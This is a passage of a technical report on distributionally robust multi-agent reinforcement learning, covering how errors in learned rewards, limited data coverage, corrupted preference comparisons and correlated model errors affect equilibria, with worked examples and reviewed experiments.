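*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) studies agents that learn while they act. These agents cannot query a simulator about any state they choose, and the worst case may involve states that they never visit in the nominal environment. Wang cites a proof by Lu and colleagues that, without further assumptions, efficient robust learning of this kind is impossible even for a single agent. For several agents, Wang reviews guarantees from Farhat and colleagues, which again grow with the number of joint actions.

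### Play without end

Warehouse robots and communication networks may run indefinitely, so their designers often care about the average reward per step. Reward errors then no longer accumulate, so if every reward could be r too high, epsilon is at most r. Transition errors can be worse than before. The machine that might break down for good earns an average of 1 in the nominal model and 0 in the worst case, however small the daily chance of a breakdown. If the machine can instead be repaired in ten days on average, and the daily chance of a breakdown is 1%, the worst-case average is 0.91.

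In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, Roch and Wang (2025) assume that every state remains reachable from every other, whatever the players do and whichever possible transition probabilities are correct. This rules out permanent breakdowns. They prove that a robust Nash equilibrium then exists in which each player's policy depends only on the current state. Such an equilibrium isn't guaranteed in general, even in ordinary average-reward games. They also show that robust equilibria of the discounted game approximate those of the average-reward game as the discount factor approaches 1.

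Players may also be unsure how much weight they or others give to the future. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* studies this uncertainty by looking for behaviour that is nearly optimal for every weighting in a small range, rather than maximizing the worst case. Suppose a player can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. The first option is better only if the first step has more than half the total weight. The optimal choice changes abruptly at one half, but both options are almost equally good near that point, so a player can shift gradually from one to the other by mixing them.

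In every finite game, a continuous choice of this kind exists for strategies that guarantee a player nearly as much as possible against any opponents, and for correlated equilibria in which the mediator keeps sending private signals throughout the game. For approximate Nash equilibria, the paper proves only that a local choice exists, under a condition that may not hold in every finite game. Under that condition, finitely many profiles cover all the possible weightings. Each profile is nearly stable throughout its own patch of weightings, but behaviour may jump between patches. The paper does not prove that a continuous choice of approximate Nash equilibria is impossible.

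It leaves open whether similar results hold for errors in the transition probabilities. In two-player zero-sum games, Solan proved in 2003 that small changes in these probabilities change the long-run value only slightly, provided that impossible transitions stay impossible. The machine that might break down for good violates that condition. Even where the condition holds, nobody knows whether a single strategy can stay nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar transition probabilities, however long the game lasts.

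## When rewards are learned from data

The bounds so far limit what a player could gain in nominal payoffs, which for a trained agent are the reward model's scores. The gain in true payoffs can be larger. When the scores for large orders were 4 points too low, the true gain at the shop's cautious profile was 5, while the nominal gain was 1.

### The guarantee in the true game

Suppose a player's true payoff function v belongs to its uncertainty set. Fix the others' strategies at a robust equilibrium, let s* be the player's own strategy there, and let s′ be any alternative. Then

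v(s′) − v(s*) ≤ v(s′) − ρ(s*) ≤ v(s′) − ρ(s′) ≤ W(s′),

where W(s′) is the width of the set at s′, the highest payoff it allows for s′ minus the lowest. The first step holds because the true payoff can't be below the worst case, and the second because s* is a worst-case best reply. A robust equilibrium is therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the true game, with epsilon at most the largest width at any single-player deviation.

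A large order with full shelves could be worth anything from 3 to 11, so the bound for the shop is 8, although the actual maximum gain is 5. The bound can't be tightened in general. In the earlier variant, where the agent still orders small although a large order has a nominal value of 9.9, the large order could truly be worth 13.9, for a gain of 7.9. The bound is twice the earlier bound of 4 because scores that are too low now matter as well as scores that are too high.

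The true payoffs may also lie outside the set. If they are within d of some function in the set at every profile, replacing that function with the true one changes each of the two payoffs being compared by at most d, so epsilon is at most the width plus 2d. This bound is of little practical use, because a developer who knew d would have chosen a larger set.

Agents that ignore the uncertainty and play an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the learned rewards have a similar guarantee. If no score is off by more than r, their profile is a 2r-Nash equilibrium of the true game, by the earlier result for games with similar payoffs. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that the bound becomes epsilon + 2r if the agents reach only an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the learned game. Robust play has the same guarantee, because an uncertainty set that allows errors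 of up to r in both directions has a width of 2r. When every payoff can be off by r independently, the two guarantees must agree because the robust and nominal equilibria are the same profiles.

Caution can even increase the incentive to deviate. At the shop's nominal equilibrium, the buying agent could raise its true payoff by at most 1, by switching to a small order if large ones are worth 4 less than their scores. At the cautious profile, it could gain up to 5. But robust play guarantees a higher minimum payoff in this example. As long as the others keep to their strategies, a player at a robust equilibrium gets a true payoff of at least ρ(s*), or ρ(s*) − d if the true payoffs lie outside the set. The buying agent is guaranteed at least 6 at the cautious profile, compared with 4 at the nominal equilibrium.

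A player that wants to limit its incentive to deviate needs a different rule, Savage's minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible gain from deviating. With full shelves, if the buying agent orders large with probability 5/8, it can gain at most 1.875 by deviating, whichever way the scores are wrong. It could gain as much as 3 if it always ordered large, and 5 if it always ordered small.

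### Which errors affect stability

Write e(s) for the true payoff of a strategy minus its nominal payoff, with the others' strategies fixed. Then

true gain from s′ = nominal gain from s′ + e(s′) − e(s*).

A reward error that depends only on what the other players do has no effect on which profiles are stable, because it cancels when a player's two strategies are compared. For example, if the buying agent's scores are 4 too high whenever the shelves are full, whatever it orders, all its deviation gains are still correct.

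Such an error can still mislead the owners about which stable profile is good for them. Candogan, Menache and colleagues call the part of a payoff that depends only on others' actions "nonstrategic". They show that changing this part alone can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal profiles, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The error also makes the minimum payoff guaranteed by robust play unreliable, unless the uncertainty set allows for the error.

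Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, measure the distance between two games in a way that ignores these harmless errors. They compare how much a player gains in each game by changing its own strategy, and the "maximum pairwise difference" is the largest gap across all players and all such changes. A Nash equilibrium of the learned game is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the true game, with epsilon no larger than this distance. The distance is at most 2r, and it can be zero even when r is large.

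This is useful when developers collect preference data. Comparing two orders placed with the shelves in the same state leaves one constant per state undetermined, and that constant depends only on the warehouse agent. Such comparisons are enough to check the buying agent's incentives, but they don't provide a floor because they don't show how much better off that agent is with the shelves in one state than in the other.

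The exemption can fail over many steps. For example, a large order today may lead the warehouse agent to clear space tomorrow. An error that occurs whenever space is clear then depends indirectly on the buying agent's own choice.

When errors do affect deviation gains, even tiny ones can have large consequences for agents that keep learning. In an example from Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, θ is a small positive number, and each cell lists the first player's payoff first.

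| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Players who take turns switching to a better action end up both playing B. If the θ in the table is replaced by −θ, the first player prefers A when the second plays B, and the players cycle forever through all four cells, including one where the second player could gain 2 by switching. Suppose the table shows the learned rewards and the version with −θ is the true game. Agents that stop learning after training keep playing B, where neither could gain more than θ in the true game, while agents that keep adapting to the true payoffs after deployment go through this cycle indefinitely.

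Potential games don't have such cycles. In these games a single function tracks every player's gains, as happens when a team shares one reward. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo show that if a game is within a distance g of a potential game, this kind of adjustment leads to profiles where no player can gain more than g times the number of joint actions. There are 4 joint actions in the shop, but about 244 million with 12 agents and 5 actions each.

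### What accuracy tests measure

The error r can be large even when the average error on the training data is low. If 1% of the shop's records concern large orders, and the scores are off by 4 for those orders and exact for all others, the average error is 0.04, but the gain from switching to a large order can be wrong by 4. The bound requires accurate rewards at every single-player deviation from the equilibrium, however rarely that deviation appears in the data.

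Most tests of reward models don't measure the size of errors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy in the usual way, as the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score, counting ties as half. If the learned scores rank every player's actions correctly against every combination of the others' actions, the learned and true games have the same pure Nash equilibria. But mixed equilibria depend on the sizes of the differences in reward, and a single wrong ranking can lead to an arbitrarily large loss of reward.

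Noisy labels make accuracy even harder to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 73% of labels on pairs whose true scores differ by one point. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models in practice at around 70%. The errors in the scores could be small or large at that accuracy.

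Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3% of familiar pairs correctly. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered this to 65.69%, and translating the prompts lowered it to 70.29%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from new human prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. They also chose the new material to be challenging, so the drop reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

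Some reward errors are systematic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models give higher scores to responses that a particular language model would be unusually likely to write. It implicates the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are also heavily represented in popular preference datasets. This suggests that reward models trained on those datasets may favour a familiar style over quality. The error cancels if all of an agent's options share the favoured style, but an agent that can choose its style has an incentive to adopt the favoured one.

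### Which data are enough

A single agent can learn a good policy from a dataset that thoroughly covers an optimal one, because it can avoid anything the data don't cover and still do about as well as the optimal policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that covering an equilibrium is not enough in a game. Their proof uses two games in which one player receives a payoff that the other tries to keep low.

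| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.5 in both games | 1 in game 1, 0 in game 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.5 in both games |

The number is the row player's payoff. The only equilibrium is Top and Left in game 1, and Bottom and Right in game 2. A dataset that contains just these two profiles covers the equilibrium of whichever game is true, but it looks the same in both. Whatever profile an algorithm picks, the two players' deviation gains add up to at least 0.5 in one of the games. The algorithm does best by having both players choose their actions with fair coin tosses, which leaves each a deviation gain of 0.25.

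Worst-case planning does not solve the problem. If the players know only that the missing numbers lie between 0 and 1, Top and Left is a robust equilibrium, because in the worst case switching lowers a player's reward by 0.5. But in game 2, each player would gain 0.5 by switching.

The data therefore have to include the deviations. A dataset has unilateral coverage if it covers a Nash equilibrium and every change of strategy by a single player from it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is enough to learn an approximate equilibrium if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. For each joint policy, their algorithm overestimates what each player could get by deviating and underestimates what it gets by staying. The differences, summed over the players, give an upper bound on their total gain from deviating. At the covered equilibrium, no player gains by deviating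 and both estimates are accurate, so the bound is small. The algorithm returns the joint policy with the smallest bound, so the true gains from deviating from that policy are also small, even if most of the game is missing from the data. In effect, it applies Savage's rule to the joint policy, minimizing the largest total gain consistent with the data.

In a one-shot game with n players and A actions each, unilateral coverage of a pure equilibrium requires only 1 + n(A − 1) joint actions, which are the equilibrium itself and every deviation from it by a single player. For 12 agents with 5 actions each, that is 49 out of 244 million. In the shop, the nominal equilibrium is a large order with cleared space, and the deviations from it are a small order with cleared space and a large order with full shelves. If the nominal equilibrium is also the true one, thousands of records of cautious trading,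 the remaining combination of a small order with full shelves, add nothing to its coverage.

Zhang and colleagues also tested different mixtures of data with a more practical algorithm. One of their environments was Overcooked, where two agents prepare meals together in a simulated kitchen. The datasets were the same size and used simulated preferences.

| Expert pairs | Expert with weaker partner | Weaker pairs | Random pairs | Average score |
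|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 222 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 239 |

The agents learned almost nothing from expert play alone, and improved most when the data included experts playing with a weaker partner. They also needed a penalty for actions that are rare in the data, without which they scored 0 on the most varied dataset. The mix of data made little difference in a simpler task where agents spread out over landmarks, and the share of expert play mattered more in a chase that required precise movement. These experiments measured the team's score, not its deviation gains, so they are better evidence for using varied data in general than for the theorem itself.

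Coverage is a particular problem for language models. Ye and colleagues study a game between two of them, in which each is rewarded when evaluators prefer its answer to the other's and penalized for moving away from an initial model. The game doesn't require scores, so it can handle cyclic preferences. In the earlier cycle among answers A, B and C, all three have equal scores, so a model trained on the scores could always answer A, which loses to C two thirds of the time. Without the penalty, a model playing the equilibrium strategy gives all three answers equally often and has at least an even chance of winning against any opponent.

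When the data are fixed in advance, the algorithm from Ye and colleagues keeps every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the model with the best worst case over those functions and all opponents. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium model's answers and those of any opponent. Ye and colleagues liken this condition to unilateral coverage and conclude that it probably fails badly for real language models. In one training run they cite, answers were on average more than e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as likely under the trained model as under the initial one. Very little can be learned about such answers from the initial model's data, so Ye and colleagues also study algorithms that collect new comparisons during training.

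### Corrupted comparisons

Even a dataset with good coverage may contain comparisons that are wrong or malicious. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, by Nika, Mandal and colleagues, models this with an attacker who can inspect all the comparisons and change a share κ of them in any way. The paper calls this share epsilon, but this report already uses epsilon for the deviation gain. Honest answers that depart from the assumed preference model also count towards κ, so the attacker need not be a real person.

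Their method has three stages:

1. For each agent, fit a reward function to the comparisons with a procedure that limits the influence of corrupted ones.
2. For each joint policy, work backwards from the last step to get a high estimate of what each agent could earn by deviating and a low estimate of what it earns by staying.
3. Choose the policy with the smallest difference between the two, summed over the agents.

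With uniform coverage, where the data cover every direction in which rewards could vary, the bound on the sum of the deviation gains grows almost in proportion to κ. With unilateral coverage it grows with √κ, so halving the bound requires cutting the corrupted share to a quarter. Under unilateral coverage the fitted reward functions may also be far from the true ones, so the method considers all the functions that fit the data about equally well and looks for those that make the deviation gains largest. Both bounds grow with the number of agents n, because they apply to the sum of all the agents' gains, and both include a term for sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

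Uniform coverage has a clear advantage only when very little of the data is corrupt, because the first rate, which is "almost in proportion" to κ, includes an extra factor of roughly e^√(ln(1/κ)). Ignoring the other constants, the first rate gives 0.086 and the second gives 0.1 at κ = 1%. At κ = 0.01%, they give 0.002 and 0.01.

Long games are a more serious problem. The first bound contains a factor of e^H, where H is the number of steps, because evaluators compare whole runs. When one run is many points better, they nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. The second bound grows only as H^(5/2), but this is still faster than the total reward, which grows as H. For 100 steps, ignoring constants, κ must be below about one in a million for the second bound to be lower than the largest possible deviation gain.

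All these results assume that rewards are linear in known features and that uncorrupted preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The two algorithms for Nash equilibria must also examine every joint policy, which is infeasible in all but tiny games. Nika and colleagues give a faster algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria, with the same √κ rate. They report no experiments and leave open whether √κ is the best possible rate when coverage is only unilateral.

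### Rewards inferred from play

Instead of asking evaluators, developers can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain the behaviour of skilled players. Even with one agent, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

Games add a further ambiguity, which Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate with two hunters. In the true game, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. An observer who sees both hunting stag learns only that neither would do better by switching alone. That is also true under a different reward function, which gives each hunter 2 if both hunt stag and −10 if both hunt hare, while if they choose differently the stag hunter gets −1 and the hare hunter gets 2. With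 these rewards, one hunting stag and the other hare is also an equilibrium, but in the true game the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching to stag.

Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the deviation gains that result from inferred rewards. When the transition probabilities are known, the bound is the expected discounted total by which the inferred rewards overstate the true ones along the equilibrium policy, plus the total by which they understate them along the deviation. (As printed, their lemma gives both reward errors the same sign.) The sum extends e(s′) − e(s*) to many steps. If no reward is off by more than r, it is at most 2r/(1 − γ). The bound includes only errors along the equilibrium and its single-player deviations, but observing an equilibrium provides no data on the deviations.

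Even finding the full set of rewards that fit the observations can be impossible. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, compare a player who always chooses action B with one who chooses action A once in a million rounds. If both are playing an exact equilibrium, A could be worth any amount less than B to the first player, but must be worth exactly as much as B to the second. No realistic number of observations is enough to tell the two players apart, and so to determine which set of payoffs is possible. Barbara and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if players choose every action they use with at least some minimum probability, or if the observer allows for approximate equilibria, although a very small allowance (epsilon) requires many more observations.

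To fix this, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that players receive an entropy bonus for randomizing, so every action appears in the data. They say the bonus also makes the equilibrium unique, but in coordination games this holds only if the bonus is large enough. In the hunting game, if rewards are symmetric and the bonuses are known, one can infer from two players' observed probabilities that stag is about 3 better than hare when the other hunts stag, and that hare is about 1 better when the other hunts hare. Stability depends only on these differences. Without such assumptions, one can infer only each action's average value against the others' current behaviour. Estimates for particular combinations of actions are very sensitive to rare actions. If an opponent takes an action 1% of the time, the bound multiplies errors in the observed probabilities by about 10,000.

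### Errors that agents share

The guarantee for the true game applies to each player separately, so it's the same whether the agents' errors are independent or identical. Total welfare does depend on this, because losses from shared errors add up, while independent errors can partly cancel. Shared errors also make it harder to choose an uncertainty set. One natural method is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, but this misses mistakes that all the models make.

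Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a language model are wrong together. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between any two copies' errors averaged 0.70. If k forecasters' errors have correlation c, the group is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

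independent forecasters. For the ten copies this is about 1.4, and no number of further copies would raise it much. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

Training on preferences seems to be one cause. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this training, at two model sizes. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one, even though both became more accurate. Across four model families, the average correlation was only 0.40.

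Other evidence suggests that using models from different developers may not help as much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But these errors are relative to actual outcomes, so even ideal forecasters would all have large errors when something unlikely happened. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that corrects for agreement due to accuracy alone and finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

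These studies tested answers and forecasts, not reward scores. If reward models' errors were as closely related as those of the ten Llama copies, disagreement between the models would be a poor guide to uncertainty. Suppose ten models each have a typical error of 1 point, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. Their scores would typically differ from their average by about 0.55 points, while the average would be off by about 0.85. If the errors were independent, these figures would be 1 and 0.32. A developer who used the spread of the scores as the radius of the uncertainty set would be cautious if the errors were independent, but with shared errors the set would often exclude the true payoffs.

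## Whether trained agents behave as the theory assumes

A good uncertainty set is no help if the agents fail to plan for it. The theorems on robust equilibria assume that:

- each player's payoffs and uncertainty set stay fixed;
- each player's strategy is an exact worst-case best reply to the others;
- all the players are playing their parts in the same equilibrium.

Training does not guarantee that agents behave as the theory assumes. Developers use a reward to shape an agent's policy, but the deployed policy runs without it, so the agent need not be maximizing any fixed payoff. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) explains that a simulated reward may misrepresent the real objective, either because the task model is incomplete or because the reward is affected by differences between simulation and deployment in what the agent observes, what its actions do and how the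 world responds. For example, a reward model with day-old stock counts can misjudge today's order.

### The cost of imperfect training

If each agent's strategy s comes within h of its highest worst-case payoff, given what the others actually do, the bound on epsilon rises by h, as shown earlier. The actual deviation gains may rise by less, or even fall. If the warehouse agent clears space by mistake 10% of the time when the order is small, it loses 0.3 on average. Its payoffs are certain, so its deviation gain is also 0.3, the full value of h. If the buying agent mistakenly orders large 10% of the time when the shelves are full, its worst-case payoff also falls by 0.3, from 6 to 5.7. But this mistake partly undoes the agent's caution, so its nominal payoff rises from 6 to 6.1 and its deviation gain falls from 1 to 0.9.

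Training errors, like reward errors, add up over many steps. If an agent's choice at every state and step is within h of the best available, given how it will play later, its whole policy could be as much as hH worse than the best policy over H steps.

### Why h is hard to measure

To estimate h, a developer can freeze the other agents, train a new agent against them and see how much better it does. If the new agent finds the strategy ŝ, the measured improvement in worst-case payoff is ρ(ŝ) − ρ(s). This cannot exceed h, because ŝ is only one of the possible alternatives. Failing to find an improvement therefore doesn't show that none exists. Suppose an agent gains 1 only if it makes the right choice between two options at each of 20 steps. There are about a million sequences, so 10,000 random attempts have about a 1% chance of finding the right one. The other 99% of the time, the developer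 would estimate h as 0 when it is 1.

Calculating ρ also requires finding the worst payoff function in the uncertainty set, and an approximate search may stop at one that is not quite the worst. The estimates of ρ(ŝ) and ρ(s) are then both too high, and their difference can be wrong in either direction.

Upper bounds on h are possible in special cases. In a small game, a computer can find one by working backwards through every state. If an agent's worst-case payoff is concave in its own action, the slope at its current action limits how much the agent could gain by changing that action. For example, if the slope is 0.01 and no alternative is more than 1.8 away, h is at most 0.018. Usually, neither method works for policies made from large neural networks.

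### Players that make mistakes and hedge

Even agents with an h of zero in training can do badly together if they learned different equilibria. With a possible error of 2 points on large orders, the shop has two robust equilibria in pure strategies, one with large orders and one with full shelves. If a buying agent that learned the first is paired with a warehouse agent that learned the second, the warehouse agent gets 2 when it could have had 8 by clearing space.

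One response is to look for a kind of equilibrium that is unique and changes gradually with the payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but give every action some probability. In the usual logit form, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(λU(a)), where U(a) is its expected payoff and λ measures how precisely the player chooses. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows the player's choice approaches an exact best reply.

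Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a version with risk aversion, the risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium. In its most common form, each player's strategy πᵢ maximizes

min over q of [uᵢ(πᵢ, q) + KL(q ‖ π₋ᵢ)/β] + entropy(πᵢ)/λ.

The player imagines that the others will play q instead of their actual strategies π₋ᵢ. The KL term penalizes q for being far from π₋ᵢ, and a larger β means more caution. KL is infinite when q includes an action the others never take, so the player only guards against actions they sometimes take. But the entropy term makes every player take every action sometimes, so no action is ruled out. Strategically robust equilibrium is a special case of the general definition that limits q to a fixed set instead of using a KL penalty.

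The earlier argument also limits how far such a profile can be from Nash equilibrium. The entropy term can make up for a loss of at most (log A)/λ, where A is the player's number of actions. If the others' actions can change its payoff by at most R, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) puts the shortfall due to risk aversion at no more than βR²/8. So

ε ≤ (log A)/λ + βR²/8.

With two actions, λ = 10, β = 0.1 and R = 4, epsilon is at most 0.27.

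### Jumps and gradual changes

Gonzales and colleagues use a simple game to show how the selected Nash equilibrium can change abruptly. Two players get 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second and 0 otherwise. Both matching profiles are equilibria for every positive α, and a rule that picks the better one switches from the first to the second when α passes 1. Raising the estimate of α from 0.999 to 1.001 therefore changes both players' actions.

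This jump does not affect epsilon, because each profile is an exact equilibrium on both sides of the switch. But if the agents estimate α separately, and one estimates 0.999 while the other estimates 1.001, they choose different actions and both get 0.

Logit players respond gradually. With λ = 1, the same change in α lowers the probability of the first action by only about 0.0005, even after each player adjusts to the other. Gonzales and colleagues prove more generally that the change in strategies is at most a constant times the largest payoff error. Entropy makes each player's objective strongly concave, so its peak can't move far when the payoffs change slightly.

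The result assumes that the equilibrium is unique, which requires enough randomness or caution. In this game with α = 1 and no risk aversion, there is one logit equilibrium if λ is at most 2 and three if it is higher. At λ = 4, both players choose the first action about 2%, 50% or 98% of the time, depending on the equilibrium. This example contradicts an appendix to the paper, which describes logit equilibria as unique in every finite game. Randomness also lowers payoffs. At λ = 1, the players match only half the time and average 0.5, while either exact matching equilibrium would give them 1.

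### Learning the equilibrium

For games with many steps, Gonzales and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. In each episode, their algorithm:

1. works backwards from the last step, using past data to estimate the value of every joint action, including a risk-adjusted estimate of what follows;
2. adds a bonus for joint actions with little data, so that the agents explore them;
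3. solves for a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium at each step, where an earlier method solved for a Nash equilibrium;
4. plays the episode with the resulting strategies and adds the results to the data.

The largest gain from deviating, averaged over K episodes, falls roughly as 1/√K until it reaches a floor set by the approximation errors. That floor grows with the number of steps, as does the loss from imperfect training. The guarantee applies to gains in the risk-adjusted payoff with the entropy bonus, not in the nominal payoff.

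The first test is a hunting game on a 9×9 grid. When two agents meet, each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The most cautious agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the least cautious settled on stag, with returns near 60. Gonzales and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant choice, but with these payoffs the two are tied, because stag is better whenever the partner is more than 50% likely to hunt it. Caution raises that threshold to 88% at β = 1, which breaks the tie in favor of hare.

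Gonzales and colleagues then made partners take a fixed action some of the time. The cautious agents kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these losses are measured as shares of each pair's starting return, so a pair that starts near 60 has to lose more than two thirds of its return before it does worse than a pair that starts near 20 and loses nothing.

The evidence from Overcooked, the simulated kitchen, is stronger because caution reduced returns only slightly there when partners behaved normally. When partners were disrupted 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return. Agents trained with the Nash method, and those trained to be noisy but not cautious, kept less than 40%. Paired with Nash-trained agents they had never met, moderately cautious agents earned about two to three times as much as their partners.

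These experiments show that hedging can help when agents don't share an equilibrium. They provide less evidence about robust-optimization equilibria, because the agents hedged against their partners' behaviour rather than errors in their rewards, and Gonzales and colleagues did not measure deviation gains.

### Training under noisy rewards

One of the first experiments on robust multi-agent learning dealt with uncertain rewards. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) adapted the robust Markov game for deep learning by giving each agent an imaginary opponent, called nature. While the agent learns to raise its return, nature learns to choose rewards that lower it. They compared this method with MADDPG, a standard non-robust algorithm, and with M3DDPG, which guards against changes in opponents' behaviour. They added several levels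 of random noise to the true rewards.

In a cooperative task, three agents had to occupy three landmarks without colliding. All the methods succeeded almost every time without noise, but only the robust agents still had a high success rate with heavy noise. In keep-away, an agent tries to occupy a target while an adversary tries to take it. The table shows how many steps per episode, on average, the agent held the target against a robust adversary.

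| Agent's training | No noise | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Robust | 5.2 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

The robust agent held the target about four times as long as the others with the most noise, but less than a third as long without noise. Imperfect training is the likelier cause of that loss. Caution should make no difference without noise, because nature can then choose only the true reward, which makes the robust game the same as the ordinary one.

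If steps on the target are a fair measure of payoff, the results of Zhang, Sun and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the agent could gain by changing its policy, which they did not measure. When both players are robust and there is no noise, the agent could gain at least 11.5 steps by switching to the MADDPG policy. With the most noise, switching to either of the other two policies would not help the agent, though switching to an untested one might.

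The method did not always help. In a deception task with the most noise, a robust adversary facing ordinary agents reached its target 50% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary adversary. The experiments also did not test a misspecified reward, which is wrong in the same direction every time. They used random noise centred on the true reward, which mostly averages out over many samples.

Later work has mostly moved away from reward errors. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, train policies not to react sharply to small changes in the environment. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study worst-case performance when the game's dynamics shift.

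### Planning for the worst approximate equilibrium

A designer who cannot make every agent robust may still be able to make one policy robust to the rest. This is the aim of a method first released as Epsilon-Robust Multi-Agent Simulation (ERMAS), which Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*. A principal, such as a government setting taxes, commits to a policy x₀, and the other agents respond with joint behaviour x. The principal chooses x₀ to achieve

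max over x₀ of min over x in E(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x),

where E(x₀) contains every approximate coarse correlated equilibrium among the other agents, a broader class than approximate Nash equilibria.

Approximate equilibria are useful here because they cover several kinds of error at once. If agents earn at most p less than their best replies would, and their true payoffs differ from the simulated ones by at most g, then they are at a (2g + p)-equilibrium of the simulated game, by the earlier result for games with similar payoffs. (Zhao and colleagues put the factor of 2 on p instead of g, and take the larger of the two terms when they should add them.) Approximate equilibria also cover cautious agents, since a robust equilibrium with shortfalls of at most r is an r-Nash equilibrium.

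Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general. For smooth games, the class used in the welfare bounds, Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find an approximately worst equilibrium. In linear congestion games, the equilibrium it finds does at least 40% as much harm to the principal as the worst one, minus a small error.

Their practical method trains the simulated agents on a mixture of their own payoffs and harm to the principal. An agent's own payoff should get more weight when its estimated deviation gain is above the allowance ε, and harm should get more when the estimate is below ε. The printed update has the opposite sign. The estimate comes from sampling, so it can miss profitable deviations, as described above. In some experiments ε is −10 or −30. A true deviation gain cannot be negative, since an agent can always gain 0 by not changing its strategy, so in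 those experiments ε is only a tuning setting for the estimate.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used random games with four players and seven actions per player. Against the agents it had trained with, a principal trained with an allowance of 50 averaged 221, while one trained in the ordinary way averaged 104. Against agents whose objectives also included harming the principal, the first scored −53 and the second −232. The results were noisy, even though the researchers kept only the best 10 of 20 training runs for each method.

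They also trained tax policies for a simulated economy in which taxpayers work, trade and learn. The policy's score multiplies equality by productivity. The taxpayers' original risk aversion was 0.23.

| Tax policy | Original taxpayers | Risk aversion 0.11 | Risk aversion 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 162 |
| Saez formula, from tax theory | 381 | 597 | 189 |
| Learned, ordinary training | 386 | 628 | 123 |
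| Learned, robust training | 375 | 646 | 164 |

When taxpayers were more risk-averse than expected, the robust policy scored a third higher than the ordinary learned one, and it scored only 3% lower with the original taxpayers. The Saez formula did better still in the more risk-averse economy, which contradicts the paper's claim that the robust policy is within the margin of error of the best in every test. The paper's headline welfare gain of 15% matches the robust policy's gain over no taxes with the original taxpayers, where ordinary training gains 18%.

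The experiments support planning for a range of approximate equilibria when agents' goals are uncertain. They don't test robust equilibria, because only the principal is cautious. *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a simulated macroeconomy, reports that adversarial training also protected policies against kinds of change that were not part of the training.

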